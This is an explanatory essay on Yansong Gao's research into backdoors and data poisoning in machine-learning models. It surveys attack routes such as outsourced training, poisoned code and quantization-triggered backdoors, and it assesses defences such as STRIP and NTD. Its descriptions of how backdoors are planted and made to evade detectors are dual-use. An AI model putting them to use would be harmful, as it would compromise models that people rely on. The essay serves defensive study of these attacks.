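# Yansong Gao on data poisoning and the machine-learning supply chain as security threats

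## How a backdoor reaches a model: Gao's six attack surfaces

Yansong (Garrison) Gao is a computer-security researcher who studies backdoors in machine-learning models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model works as its owner expects. Since 2019, Gao and co-authors have argued that the ordinary way of building models gives attackers realistic chances to plant backdoors, because few developers make every part themselves. Developers pay other companies to train their models, start from models that strangers have published, and gather data from many contributors.

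Gao is a lecturer at the University of Western Australia and was previously a Senior Research Scientist at Data61, the data-science arm of the Australian research agency CSIRO. Most of the position comes from two papers with Gao as first author. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector that checks inputs while a model is in use. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field and sorted the attacker's routes into six "attack surfaces". On many of the later backdoor papers in Gao's *Publications (full list)*, a student or colleague is first author and Gao is the corresponding author.

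### What a backdoor does

The 2020 review illustrates the idea with face recognition. A backdoored system identifies people correctly unless they are wearing a particular pair of black-framed glasses. It identifies anyone wearing those as an administrator. Only the attacker, who chose the glasses, knows what they do.

Researchers judge such an attack by two numbers. Clean data accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If F is the backdoored model, x is a clean input and Δ is the trigger, then F(x) is almost always the right answer and F(x + Δ) is almost always the attacker's chosen class, regardless of x.

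A small experiment in the STRIP paper shows how a backdoored model can pass a buyer's accuracy test. Gao and colleagues stamped a square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 handwritten digits in a training set and relabelled those 600 as sevens. The trained model read clean digits with 98.86% accuracy, about as well as a model without a backdoor, but it read digits with the square as sevens 99.86% of the time. A buyer who tests the model on held-out digits measures only its accuracy on clean digits, since none of them has the square, and a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor.

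The 600 relabelled digits are an example of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data. The older form of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, and the owner is likely to notice the drop. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data, by altering the model's internal values or the code that trains it.

With adversarial examples, unlike backdoors, the attacker leaves the model alone and computes a small change to an input that makes the model misread it. The change usually works on only one input. Even for a "universal" patch, which fools the model on many inputs, the model determines the pattern, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger, including an object from a shop. Gao and colleagues regard this freedom as the backdoor's great strength, especially in front of a camera, where light and angle spoil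 delicate patterns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, were less impressed by the usual pixel-pattern backdoor because it achieves what an adversarial patch achieves but requires the attacker to change the model as well as the input. Both descriptions are right. The route into the model matters so much to Gao's argument because only an attacker who can get at the model, its data or its code can use the freedom to choose a trigger.

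Backdoors also differ in whose inputs the trigger affects. The glasses work on any wearer, so that backdoor is source-agnostic. If they worked only on wearers from classes the attacker had picked, such as the night staff, the backdoor would be source-specific. The review calls these two kinds class-agnostic and class-specific, and notes that most attacks and most defences published by 2020 dealt with the source-agnostic kind.

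### Six routes compared

Gao and colleagues classified attacks by the stage of a model's lifecycle they affect and by what the attacker has to see or change. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Attack surface | What the attacker sees and changes | Choice of trigger | Attack success | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Changes library code; sees neither the training data nor the finished model | Free, but fixed in advance | High | Anyone who trains with the code; widest reach |
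| Outsourcing | Sees and changes data, model and training process | Free | Very high | The provider's customers |
| Pretrained models | Controls the published model, not the user's later adaptation of it | Usually computed, so less free | Medium | Everyone who builds on the model; wide |
| Data collection | Plants some training data; does not control training | Limited by the need to pass inspection | Medium | Everyone who trains on the data; wide |
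| Collaborative learning | Changes its own data and model updates; sees the shared model | Free | High | Users of the shared model |
| Post-deployment | Sees the running model and changes its stored values | Usually computed, so less free | Medium | The deployment under attack |

The success ratings summarise work published by 2020. Gao and colleagues say that code poisoning, pretrained models and data collection have many potential victims. The other entries in the last column follow from how each attack works.

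### Outsourced training

In outsourcing, a user who lacks the skill or hardware to train a model supplies the data, specifies the architecture and pays a third party to do the rest. A dishonest provider can then backdoor the model, as Gao's team did with the digits. BadNets, the 2017 work that helped start the field, studied this setting. The provider also controls the training objective and can add a term that rewards the model for evading a known detector. Gao and colleagues call outsourcing the easiest backdoor attack to carry out.

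In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), on which Gao is corresponding author, Ma, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in object detectors, the systems that draw boxes around people and cars in a video. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. The team filmed volunteers in this and other shirts, drew boxes around everybody except the person in the blue shirt, and added the frames to the training data. The trained detectors usually missed people wearing the blue shirt. Across 19 videos and about 11,800 frames, the attack's average success rate against each of three one-stage detectors exceeded 98% in nearly all of six general settings, with clean accuracy unchanged.

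Poisoning the data alone was not enough to backdoor Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. The team also had to change the training procedure, and the attack then had an average success rate of up to 94%. An outsider who could only contribute images could not have made that change, so this is good evidence for ranking outsourcing first in the control it gives an attacker.

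Ma and colleagues also compared their backdoor, which succeeded at least 90% of the time, with published adversarial patches for hiding people, which had succeeded 17% to 64% of the time. The patches were tested on an older detector and different footage, so the comparison only loosely supports Gao's view of the backdoor's strength.

It is less clear how many organisations outsource training on these terms. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues thought the outsourcing scenario a poor fit for security companies, which are risk-averse and either train in-house or rent only the hardware and keep control of the software. Renting out hardware does not give a provider the powers that the review attributes to a dishonest trainer. Outsourcing has remained a concern for organisations without that expertise. In *On Model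 Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues, with Gao again as corresponding author, still described it as a factor that often raises the risk. *Lie Detector* (2025) likewise starts from the premise that institutions often rely on third-party cloud providers for training, and proposes obtaining two independently trained models and looking for inconsistencies between them. The 2020 review had suggested a similar idea, a majority vote among models from suppliers who do not collude, because two attackers would be unlikely to choose the same trigger.

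### Pretrained models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly download a trained one and adapt it. An image model has roughly two parts. A feature extractor turns pixels into general descriptions, such as edges and shapes, and a classifier turns those descriptions into labels. The developer typically replaces the classifier and keeps the extractor, perhaps retraining some of it on a small dataset. A backdoor in the extractor can therefore carry over into the adapted model.

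A single poisoned model can reach many users this way, but the attacker does not know which labels they will want or how much of the model they will retrain. In the "latent backdoor" that Yao and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker guesses a label that some future user will add, such as the face of a well-known executive. The attacker retrains the model to recognise that face, ties the trigger to the pattern the face produces deep inside the network, then deletes the label and publishes the model. Once the label is deleted, an inspector cannot find it, but the backdoor becomes active if a company later adds the executive to its own system. In one example, the trigger is tied to the 14th of 16 layers, and the success rate drops almost to zero when the user retrains from an earlier layer, such as the 10th. Gao and colleagues remark that users do this fairly often.

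When Ma and colleagues repeated the T-shirt attack through a pretrained model, its average success rate fell to 78% on CenterNet, one of their three one-stage detectors. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports a far steeper drop. Classical backdoors that succeeded more than 99% of the time in image classification had a success rate of almost 0% in most cases once the model had been adapted to object detection. An attack designed to survive the adaptation did much better. Download counts therefore overstate the reach of a backdoor, though less so when the attacker has planned for the adaptation.

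Some users deploy a published model without adapting it. Gao and colleagues note that an attack that relies on this is to some extent an outsourcing attack, because the victim uses the model exactly as the attacker trained it.

This attack surface has grown since 2020. Developers of language models and agents now take parts from public hubs such as Hugging Face, and according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), backdoors in models distributed there survive standard functional testing. Developers also use more kinds of parts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without changing its main weights), tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads), and repositories containing code that runs when the model loads. An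 attack through such a repository could fit either the pretrained-model or the poisoned-code category in the review. Vision researchers also still use the older scenario. *DETOUR* (2026) assumes that the attacker is a malicious model provider with complete control of training, and justifies this by arguing that people reuse pretrained detectors to save money.

### Collected data

An attacker can poison collected data without working for the victim's company or having a contract with it, because many datasets depend on volunteers or on material from the web. However, the attacker cannot alter the training process, and somebody may look at the data before it is used. Anyone who did would quickly notice a three relabelled as a seven, as in the digit experiment.

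Attackers answer this with "clean-label" poisoning, in which every planted example has a label that a human would accept. In one version, an attacker alters a picture of a fish so that it still looks like a fish but produces the features of a particular dog inside the network. Annotators label it a fish, and the trained model later classifies that dog as a fish. The early form of this attack worked about 60% of the time on models trained from scratch, and the attacker needed complete knowledge of the victim's model. It also affected only chosen images and used no trigger, so it is a borderline case of a backdoor attack. Later versions required less knowledge and worked better.

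The review's most concrete case is malware detection, from the work of Severi and colleagues. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train their classifiers, and they get many of them from platforms where anybody can submit a file. The platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines over it, so an attacker controls the file but not the label. The attack goes as follows:

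1. The attacker takes harmless programs and gives them an unusual combination of properties, the trigger.
2. The attacker submits them. The antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and they end up in training sets.
3. The classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless software.
4. The attacker gives real malware the same properties and releases it.

To choose the properties, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a classifier towards one verdict or the other. They tested the attack on a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 training files. When the attacker could set any feature, poisoning 1% of the files and using eight of the 2,351 features cut the classifier's accuracy on marked malware from 100% to below 3% on average. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1%. A real attacker has to keep the programs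 working and so could change only 17 features, which meant poisoning about 2% of the training set to match the earlier result. That 2% is a share of the whole training set and the planted files are harmless programs, though Gao and colleagues cite it as a share of malware.

The attack is weaker but still works when the attacker knows less. A constrained attacker who could only query the model and poisoned 1% of the training data reduced its accuracy on marked malware to 44.62%, so more than half of that malware got through.

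This is the best supported of the review's scenarios, because the attacker exploits a documented business practice. The percentages make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be, though. One per cent of the experimental set is 6,000 files, but at the commercial sizes Severi and colleagues report, it would be between a hundred thousand and more than a million, which would be much harder to submit without drawing attention. In *Deep Learning Backdoor Defense via Adaptive Trigger Collisions in Latent Space*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) still treat manipulation of externally sourced training data as a severe risk.

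### Shared training and running models

Collaborative learning spreads training over many participants. In federated learning, its best-known form, a server sends a model to, say, thousands of phones. Each phone trains the model on local data and returns the updated version, and the server averages the results. The raw data never leave the phones, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from checking what anyone trained on. In experiments that Gao and colleagues review, one malicious participant, selected for a single round, gave the shared model a backdoor with a 100% success rate. The backdoor faded as training continued, but an attacker who controlled no more than 1% of the participants could maintain it. Attackers can also split a trigger among several participants, each training on one sticker out of four, so that only the full set activates the backdoor.

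Post-deployment attacks alter a model once it is in service. One route is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring cells, possibly in the memory of another customer on the same cloud machine. Gao has also published on Rowhammer itself, which may explain why the review gives post-deployment attacks their own category. Researchers found that flipping 84 of the 88 million bits that encode a model's weights would install a backdoor. They calculated which bits to flip but did not physically flip them. The attacker has to know the model's internals and gain access to the machine it runs on, but the attack avoids every check made before deployment.

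### Control against reach

Outsourcing gives an attacker almost every advantage except a large number of potential victims. Gao and colleagues rank code poisoning, by contrast, as the attack surface that requires the least from the attacker and could affect the most victims.

Their example is the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who tampered with the code that computes the loss, the number that measures a model's error and that training tries to reduce. The altered code takes each batch of the user's data, makes copies with the trigger and the attacker's label on the spot, and returns a combined loss:

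loss = α₀ · (main task) + α₁ · (backdoor task) + α₂ · (evading defences)

The last term is optional. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model, and so cannot tune the weights α by hand. Badly chosen weights would ruin either the backdoor or the model, so the code computes them during training. It finds non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimise the combined gradient (the direction in which training will push the model). This balances the conflicting tasks. In one demonstration, a model for counting faces in a photograph also learned to recognise particular people.

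It is fair to say that this attacker needs least, with two qualifications. Gao and colleagues write that the attack requires no knowledge of the model, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures. More importantly, the ranking is based on what the attacker must see of the victim's project, not on the work of getting malicious code into a library that people use. That was not very hard in 2020, when the tests in three popular repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its values, and manual review was the only other safeguard. Still, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspecting the source code can find this kind of backdoor, whereas nobody can find a trigger by reading a model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* similarly describes today's model files as large, opaque and hard to inspect.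 *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary software supply-chain attacks on the grounds that a backdoor changes the behaviour of the model itself instead of adding malware.

Code poisoning also complicates the review's advice that suppliers of critical systems should collect the data, train the model and test it in-house. Gao and colleagues expect this to remove nearly all backdoor threats, since an attacker usually has to tamper with the data or the model. It would protect against a dishonest trainer, a poisoned download and data from strangers, but the supplier would probably still import its training framework from a public repository, where the code could be poisoned.

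## Why Gao designs for a defender with few resources

Gao prefers defences that need little computation and are easy to run, because people who outsource training for lack of hardware or skill are also badly placed to check the model they get back. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues point out that training a large network can take days or weeks on a cluster of processors, which most individuals and even most businesses lack.

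The 2020 review describes a mismatch between attacker and defender when training is outsourced. The outsourced trainer is the most capable attacker on any of the six surfaces, while the customer, who has only a finished model and some test data, is the least capable defender. Gao and colleagues therefore want designers of defences to plan for that customer. They say much the same about people who adapt pretrained models, who rarely have large clusters either.

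Many defences fail this test because the defender must train reference models, often including some with deliberate backdoors, to learn what score separates clean models from backdoored ones. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues object that anyone with the skill and computing power to do this could reasonably have trained the original model too. The review adds that a threshold learned from reference models may be wrong for an unusual task.

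The objection works well against methods that involve training thousands of models, but it doesn't hold in general. Checking a model can cost far less than training it, so some customers could afford the check but not the training. Others use a pretrained model because they are short of data rather than hardware. A hub that distributes a model to thousands of users could also inspect it once for all of them.

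*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), a later paper that Gao co-wrote, describes the same kind of user, one who lacks computing power, expertise or both. Yet it assumes this user can run advanced detectors on the model before deployment and on the inputs afterwards. The assumption is sensible in a paper about an attack because it makes the attack harder, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such users cannot run most of these detectors.

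### What each kind of defence demands

Gao and colleagues sort defences into four classes: blind removal, offline inspection, online inspection and removal after detection.

Blind removal means trying to remove any backdoor without first looking for one. In Fine-Pruning, for example, the defender deletes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them, and then briefly retrains the rest. The model can lose a good deal of accuracy, usually for no benefit, since most models are clean. Another method, RAB, offers a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only triggers that change the input slightly, and the defender may have to train about 1,000 models.

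Offline inspection checks the training data or the model before deployment. Activation Clustering checks the data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the activity in its last hidden layer for every example, and splits each class into two groups. If the groups are clearly distinct, one of them is probably poisoned. This works only if the defender has the poisoned examples. Checks on the model don't require them, but they usually take a lot of computing power and expertise.

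Online inspection happens while the model is in use. The defender examines each input, as in STRIP, or watches the model's internal behaviour. The defender still has to prepare beforehand, for example by using clean inputs to set an alarm threshold.

After detecting a backdoor, a defender can try to remove it. If the poisoned data are available, the defender can delete them and retrain the model. Otherwise the defender has to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the model to ignore it, and the reconstruction is often inexact. In the worst case of one experiment that the review cites, the real trigger still worked about half the time after this retraining. A later method reduced that rate to 9.1%, but only by assuming that the defender knew the trigger's size and shape.

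The review also rates individual methods by what they require from the defender. The table lists six of these ratings, including those for Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS, three model checks explained below.

| Defence | Class in the review | Computing power | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Blind removal | Medium | High |
| Activation Clustering | Offline, data | Medium | Medium |
| Neural Cleanse | Offline, model | High | High |
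| MNTD | Offline, model | Very high | High |
| ABS | Online, model | High | High |
| STRIP | Online, inputs | Low | None |

STRIP is the only method in the full comparison rated "none" for expertise. Gao and colleagues were rating their own work, but the rating is plausible because a STRIP user does not have to train anything.

A table in the review lists the defences that might work on each attack surface. Online inspection of inputs appears for five of the six, all except collaborative learning. Offline inspection of data appears only for data collection, because attackers on the other surfaces rarely give the defender their poisoned examples. Offline inspection of the model appears for four surfaces, but the review's text suggests that it also suits data collection, so the table may slightly overstate the advantage of online inspection. Offline model inspection is certain to miss only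 attacks that come after deployment. The case for online inspection therefore depends less on how many surfaces it covers than on the resources it needs and how far a defender can trust a check made before deployment.

### Three pre-deployment checks under ordinary conditions

Gao's group has published two studies that weaken that trust. In the first, *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), Qiu, Ma and colleagues, with Gao as corresponding author, re-examined Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. They used the published code and kept to the kinds of backdoor each method was supposed to catch, but varied ordinary things such as network depth or training length.

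Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut. For each class, the defender computes the smallest change that would push inputs from every other class into it. A backdoor should make one class unusually easy to reach, because a small trigger is enough. The method compares the sizes of these changes using an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 indicates with more than 95% confidence that the model is backdoored.

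With only two classes, the index is always the same. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so each size's distance from it equals the MAD. Dividing that distance by 1.4826 times the MAD gives 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A malware classifier that sorts programs into harmless and malicious would therefore always pass, even if it had been poisoned in the way that Severi and colleagues demonstrated.

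Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on large networks. Qiu and colleagues trained four architectures on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), making one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. The method told the clean model from the backdoored one in only one combination. It flagged both as backdoored in two combinations and passed both as clean in five. Because there was only one pair per combination, the results show that the check can fail on deep networks but not how often it does.

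ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, tests neurons one at a time. The defender changes one neuron's activity, holds the rest of its layer fixed, and sees whether the score for some class jumps. For the most suspicious neurons, the defender then tries to reconstruct a trigger, and if a reconstruction works on more than 88% of clean inputs, the model counts as backdoored. (The 2020 review filed ABS under online inspection, but Qiu and colleagues treat it as a one-off check.)

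ABS missed backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time when 11% of the training data was poisoned, which is already a high share and far above the one in Gao's digit experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ABS relies on the backdoor sitting in one or a few neurons, which may happen only when an attacker poisons about half the data. They also evaded ABS by spreading the backdoor across the network, although that test is closer to a purpose-built attack than the others.

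To use Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a defender trains thousands of small "shadow" models, some clean and some backdoored, and then uses their outputs to train another classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Its inventors judged it by AUC, which measures how well the scores rank a collection of models, where 50% is no better than chance. A customer with one model needs a cut-off score instead. When Qiu and colleagues applied a cut-off from the training models to new ones, accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about what guessing would give.

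Even the ranking was fragile. In one test, the AUC fell from 96% to 50% when the clean models had eight rounds of training instead of four. On 40 fully trained models of a different architecture, the AUC was 43%, and it dropped to 13% when the clean models had twice as much training as the backdoored ones. MNTD's classifier had apparently learned to detect how thoroughly a model was trained more than whether it had a backdoor.

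MNTD also best illustrates Gao's argument about how much computation a defense requires. Training its 4,096 shadow models took 14 hours, even though they were small and only partly trained. Fully training one ResNet50, a much larger standard network, took about an hour on the same kind of task. A customer able to run 14 hours of training would have had little reason to outsource it.

Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three and MNTD the least. They did not test any run-time detector the same way, so the study lowers confidence in pre-deployment checks without showing that run-time checks would do better.

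### A backdoor that appears after compression

The second study concerns a model that changes after the customer has checked it. Phones and small devices often cannot run a model in its original form, so developers compress it. Quantization, a standard kind of compression, converts the model's weights from 32-bit decimal numbers to whole numbers, typically 8-bit. The rounding loses information. For example, 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11.

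In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues, with Gao again as corresponding author, showed that an attacker can exploit this loss. The attacker supplies a full-precision model in which the trigger does nothing. When the customer compresses the model with ordinary tools, the backdoor starts working.

Ma and colleagues tried the attack on three architectures and three datasets, using TensorFlow Lite, a Google toolkit that was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020. Before compression, the trigger worked at most 1.04% of the time, which they attributed to the model's ordinary errors. After compression, it worked at least 98.79% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed normal. The attack was about as successful on the rival toolkit PyTorch Mobile. Google's team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not solve the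 problem, because the weakness comes from the general design of this kind of compression.

Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and STRIP all failed to find the backdoor in the full-precision models because those models showed no backdoor behaviour. On the compressed models, STRIP could separate inputs with the trigger from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in four of the nine cases, but ABS and MNTD still failed. When the team made the backdoor source-specific, all four methods failed even after compression.

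A customer could inspect the compressed model instead, but Ma and colleagues give three reasons why few would. Most detectors are built for full-precision numbers, and converting the compressed file back takes specialist knowledge. Compressed models also run very slowly on an ordinary computer; the team's machine took about six seconds to classify one image. Finally, a customer who makes several compressed versions for different devices would have to inspect every one.

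When a model passes a check, then, the defender learns only about the exact version checked. A capable defender could still inspect the compressed version offline, as Ma and colleagues recommend. But a run-time check works on whichever version is in use, which is an advantage for the customers Gao has in mind.

Ma and colleagues also suggest adding a little random noise to the weights before compressing them, a remedy that needs no training. In tests on two models, a small amount of noise disabled the backdoor and barely affected accuracy, but a larger amount partly restored the backdoor. The customer would not notice the difference, because accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes and only the attacker has the trigger, so the customer would have to choose the amount partly by guesswork.

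### What run-time checks cost

Run-time checks also take computing resources. In a test on traffic signs, Gao and colleagues found that the model took 4.63 milliseconds to classify an image and that STRIP added 6.125 milliseconds, more than doubling the total. They suggest running the extra predictions in parallel on several copies of the model, but a defender with few resources may not have the hardware. The delay also applies to every input for as long as the model is in service, whereas an offline check adds no delay once it is finished. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues consider it preferable to inspect the model, despite the failures they found.

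A run-time check also leaves the backdoor in place and raises an alarm only when somebody presents the trigger, so the defender has to catch every attempt. This may be good enough at a door where a guard can step in, but a self-driving car that rejects its own reading of a stop sign still has to decide what to do next.

STRIP, like most defences in the 2020 review, also requires a small held-out set of inputs without triggers. A customer who supplied the training data will have some, but the server in collaborative learning may have none. For this reason, the review lists only offline model inspection as a defence for collaborative learning, and DeepInspect is the only candidate it names. DeepInspect reconstructs training data from the model, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping that data private.

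Defenders with more resources can combine methods. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors that the US government started in 2019, came to favour this approach. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), calls redundancy in defences a critical insight of the programme, and says that detecting and mitigating backdoors is still difficult and requires more research. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) maintains that a trainer can plant a backdoor that the customer can never detect. If so, some backdoors may evade any combination of defences.

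The review advises developing models for critical systems in-house, which would avoid most of the problem, though Gao and colleagues consider a majority vote among models from several suppliers more practical. In-house development does not help a customer who outsourced for lack of skill or hardware. It makes more sense for the operator of a power grid, who can justify the expense of training a model by the damage that a backdoor could do.

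## How Gao's run-time detectors work and where they fail

Gao and co-authors proposed two main ways to detect a trigger while a model is in use. STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", disturbs the input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. NTD compares the answer with evidence from a second model. Neither requires customers to train anything, so both suit those with few resources.

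### Blending the input

STRIP exploits the strength of a source-agnostic backdoor, which is that its trigger works on any image. The trigger should therefore still work after the defender blends the image with another. Gao and colleagues blend a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, and the model's predictions vary. When the 8 has the attacker's square in its corner, the model classifies every blend as a 7.

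The check has four steps:

1. Copy the incoming input N times and blend each copy with a clean image drawn at random from the held-out set.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of each prediction, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and average the N results.
4. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

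In symbols, where yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for blend n:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

With ten classes, a prediction that puts all the probability on one class has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform prediction has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes across the blends, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. If the model confidently classified the blends of a clean digit as ten different digits, H would be 0 and the check would raise a false alarm. Blending usually leaves a model unsure, so the two measures tend to agree. But the margin is smaller for digits, because H averaged only about 0.2 bits for clean digits, compared with about 1 bit for clean CIFAR10 photographs.

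The user sets the threshold using only clean inputs. They compute H for each one, fit a normal distribution to the results, and choose the value below which, say, 1% of clean inputs would fall. That 1% is the false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs the detector wrongly flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of trigger inputs it lets through, which the user cannot measure without knowing the trigger.

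STRIP uses only the model's inputs and output probabilities, so it works without knowing the architecture or weights. A customer could apply it to a model on somebody else's server if the server returns probabilities and not just a label.

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 trigger inputs for each and 100 blends per input. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the false acceptance rate was 0% for four of them: a heart on MNIST digits, two triggers on CIFAR10, and one on GTSRB traffic signs. It was 1.85% for the fifth, a square on MNIST. The researchers write that a 1% false rejection rate always keeps false acceptance below 1%, which is true of the average but not of the square. Lowering false acceptance to 0.75% for the square requires a false rejection rate of 3%.

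STRIP also caught triggers of unusual size and visibility. At a 0.5% false rejection rate, it missed 0.10% of inputs with a 90% transparent trigger. It missed none with a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, but the margin was thin, since the highest entropy for a triggered input was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean input was 0.0035.

Fewer blends make the check faster. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate all the trigger inputs from the clean ones, and those ten extra predictions took up nearly all of STRIP's delay of about 6 milliseconds. A user can choose the number of blends, N, without any trigger inputs by raising it until the spread of entropies for clean inputs stabilizes.

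### Text and sound

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. For audio, the defender adds another recording to the input. Texts cannot be added together this way, so the defender replaces a random 70% of the words with the most distinctive words from other texts.

The table gives false acceptance rates at two false rejection rates, with the MNIST square for comparison.

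| Task and model | At 1% false rejection | At 3% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, square trigger | 1.85% | 0.75% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 7.10% | 2.05% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 19.6% | 3.50% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 6.10% | 0.15% |
| Spoken digits, network reading raw sound | 7.10% | 5.30% |
| Spoken digits, network reading spectrograms | 7.80% | 5.45% |

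The paper's abstract reports averages of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at 3% false rejection. The three text results average 1.9%. The audio figure is for only one of the two models, after Gao and colleagues excluded trigger inputs that failed to fool it. That exclusion is reasonable, but with it the two models average 4.5%. The rise in text errors at 1% false rejection matters more, because a service with many honest users may not tolerate three false alarms in every hundred inputs.

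The word-replacement method also works better against long triggers. The triggers in these tests were seven or ten words scattered through the text. Each word survives in about 30% of the copies, so a typical copy keeps two or three of them. A one-word trigger would disappear from most copies.

### A second model

*NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021), on which Gao is corresponding author, relies instead on a second model. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, but a backdoor normally works only in the model the attacker tampered with. The customer therefore downloads the second model from a different source and uses it as a feature extractor. When the main model assigns an input to a class, NTD uses the extractor to compare the input with a few clean examples of that class. If a picture of cattle carries a trigger and the main model classifies it as an elephant, its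 features should bear little resemblance to those of real elephants, and NTD flags the input.

The results depended on the task:

- **Faces.** With one threshold for all 79 people and a target of 1% false rejection, false acceptance was 1.9% for one trigger and 2.2% for another. Separate thresholds for individual people brought it close to zero.
- **Chinese traffic signs.** At a target of 5% false rejection, false acceptance ranged from 1.6% to 4.4%. The second model had learned from German signs.
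- **Animals.** At a target of 6%, false acceptance ranged from 0.6% for spiders to 23.5% for dogs. The dog pictures varied a good deal among themselves and shared features with the horses, cattle and sheep.

Li and colleagues did not train any backdoored models for these tests. They assumed that the trigger always succeeded and measured whether the second model detected the wrong class. The error rates therefore measure how well the extractor distinguishes classes, and the claim that NTD works on every type of backdoor depends on the argument about transfer.

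NTD can use a stricter threshold where users can try again, such as at a door with face recognition. If it wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate attempts, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The attacker also gets three tries, but in tests on five animals false acceptance stayed at or below 0.4%. Actual false rejection was 0.9% to 2.5%, higher than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be when the same person stands in the same light.

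NTD resembles the majority vote among several suppliers' models that Gao and colleagues proposed in the 2020 review, in which two clean models can outvote a third that has a backdoor. NTD costs less because it needs only one extra model, which can be a free download trained for a similar but not identical task. Unlike a vote, though, NTD can only raise an alarm and doesn't produce an answer.

Both methods fail if the models share a backdoor. Li and colleagues think this very unlikely, and they note that even a backdoored extractor is useful if it responds to a different trigger. Their argument is convincing when the attacker is a dishonest trainer who does not know which public model the customer has in reserve, but less so when the attacker poisons something that both models are made from. Two suppliers who gather pictures from the web may pick up the same planted examples, and two who train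 with the same poisoned library may both end up with its backdoor. Li and colleagues tested neither case. To be safe, the customer would need models that differ in data and software as well as supplier, which a buyer without expertise would find hard to check.

### Backdoors that need more than a trigger

STRIP relies on the trigger controlling the prediction whatever else is in the picture. This isn't true of a source-specific backdoor, which also depends on the input's class, and blending obscures the class. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues made a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR10 classes. The trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropies of trigger and clean inputs still differed as groups, so a defender with some trigger inputs to study might have told them apart. A customer normally has none, and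 Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against source-specific backdoors.

Gao and co-authors presented the horizontal class backdoor in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*. It activates only when an input contains both the trigger and a harmless feature that can occur in any class. For example, sunglasses might make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as an administrator, but only if the wearer is smiling. The backdoor can evade many defences because they look for behaviour shared by all inputs of a class, and only some inputs in each class activate it.

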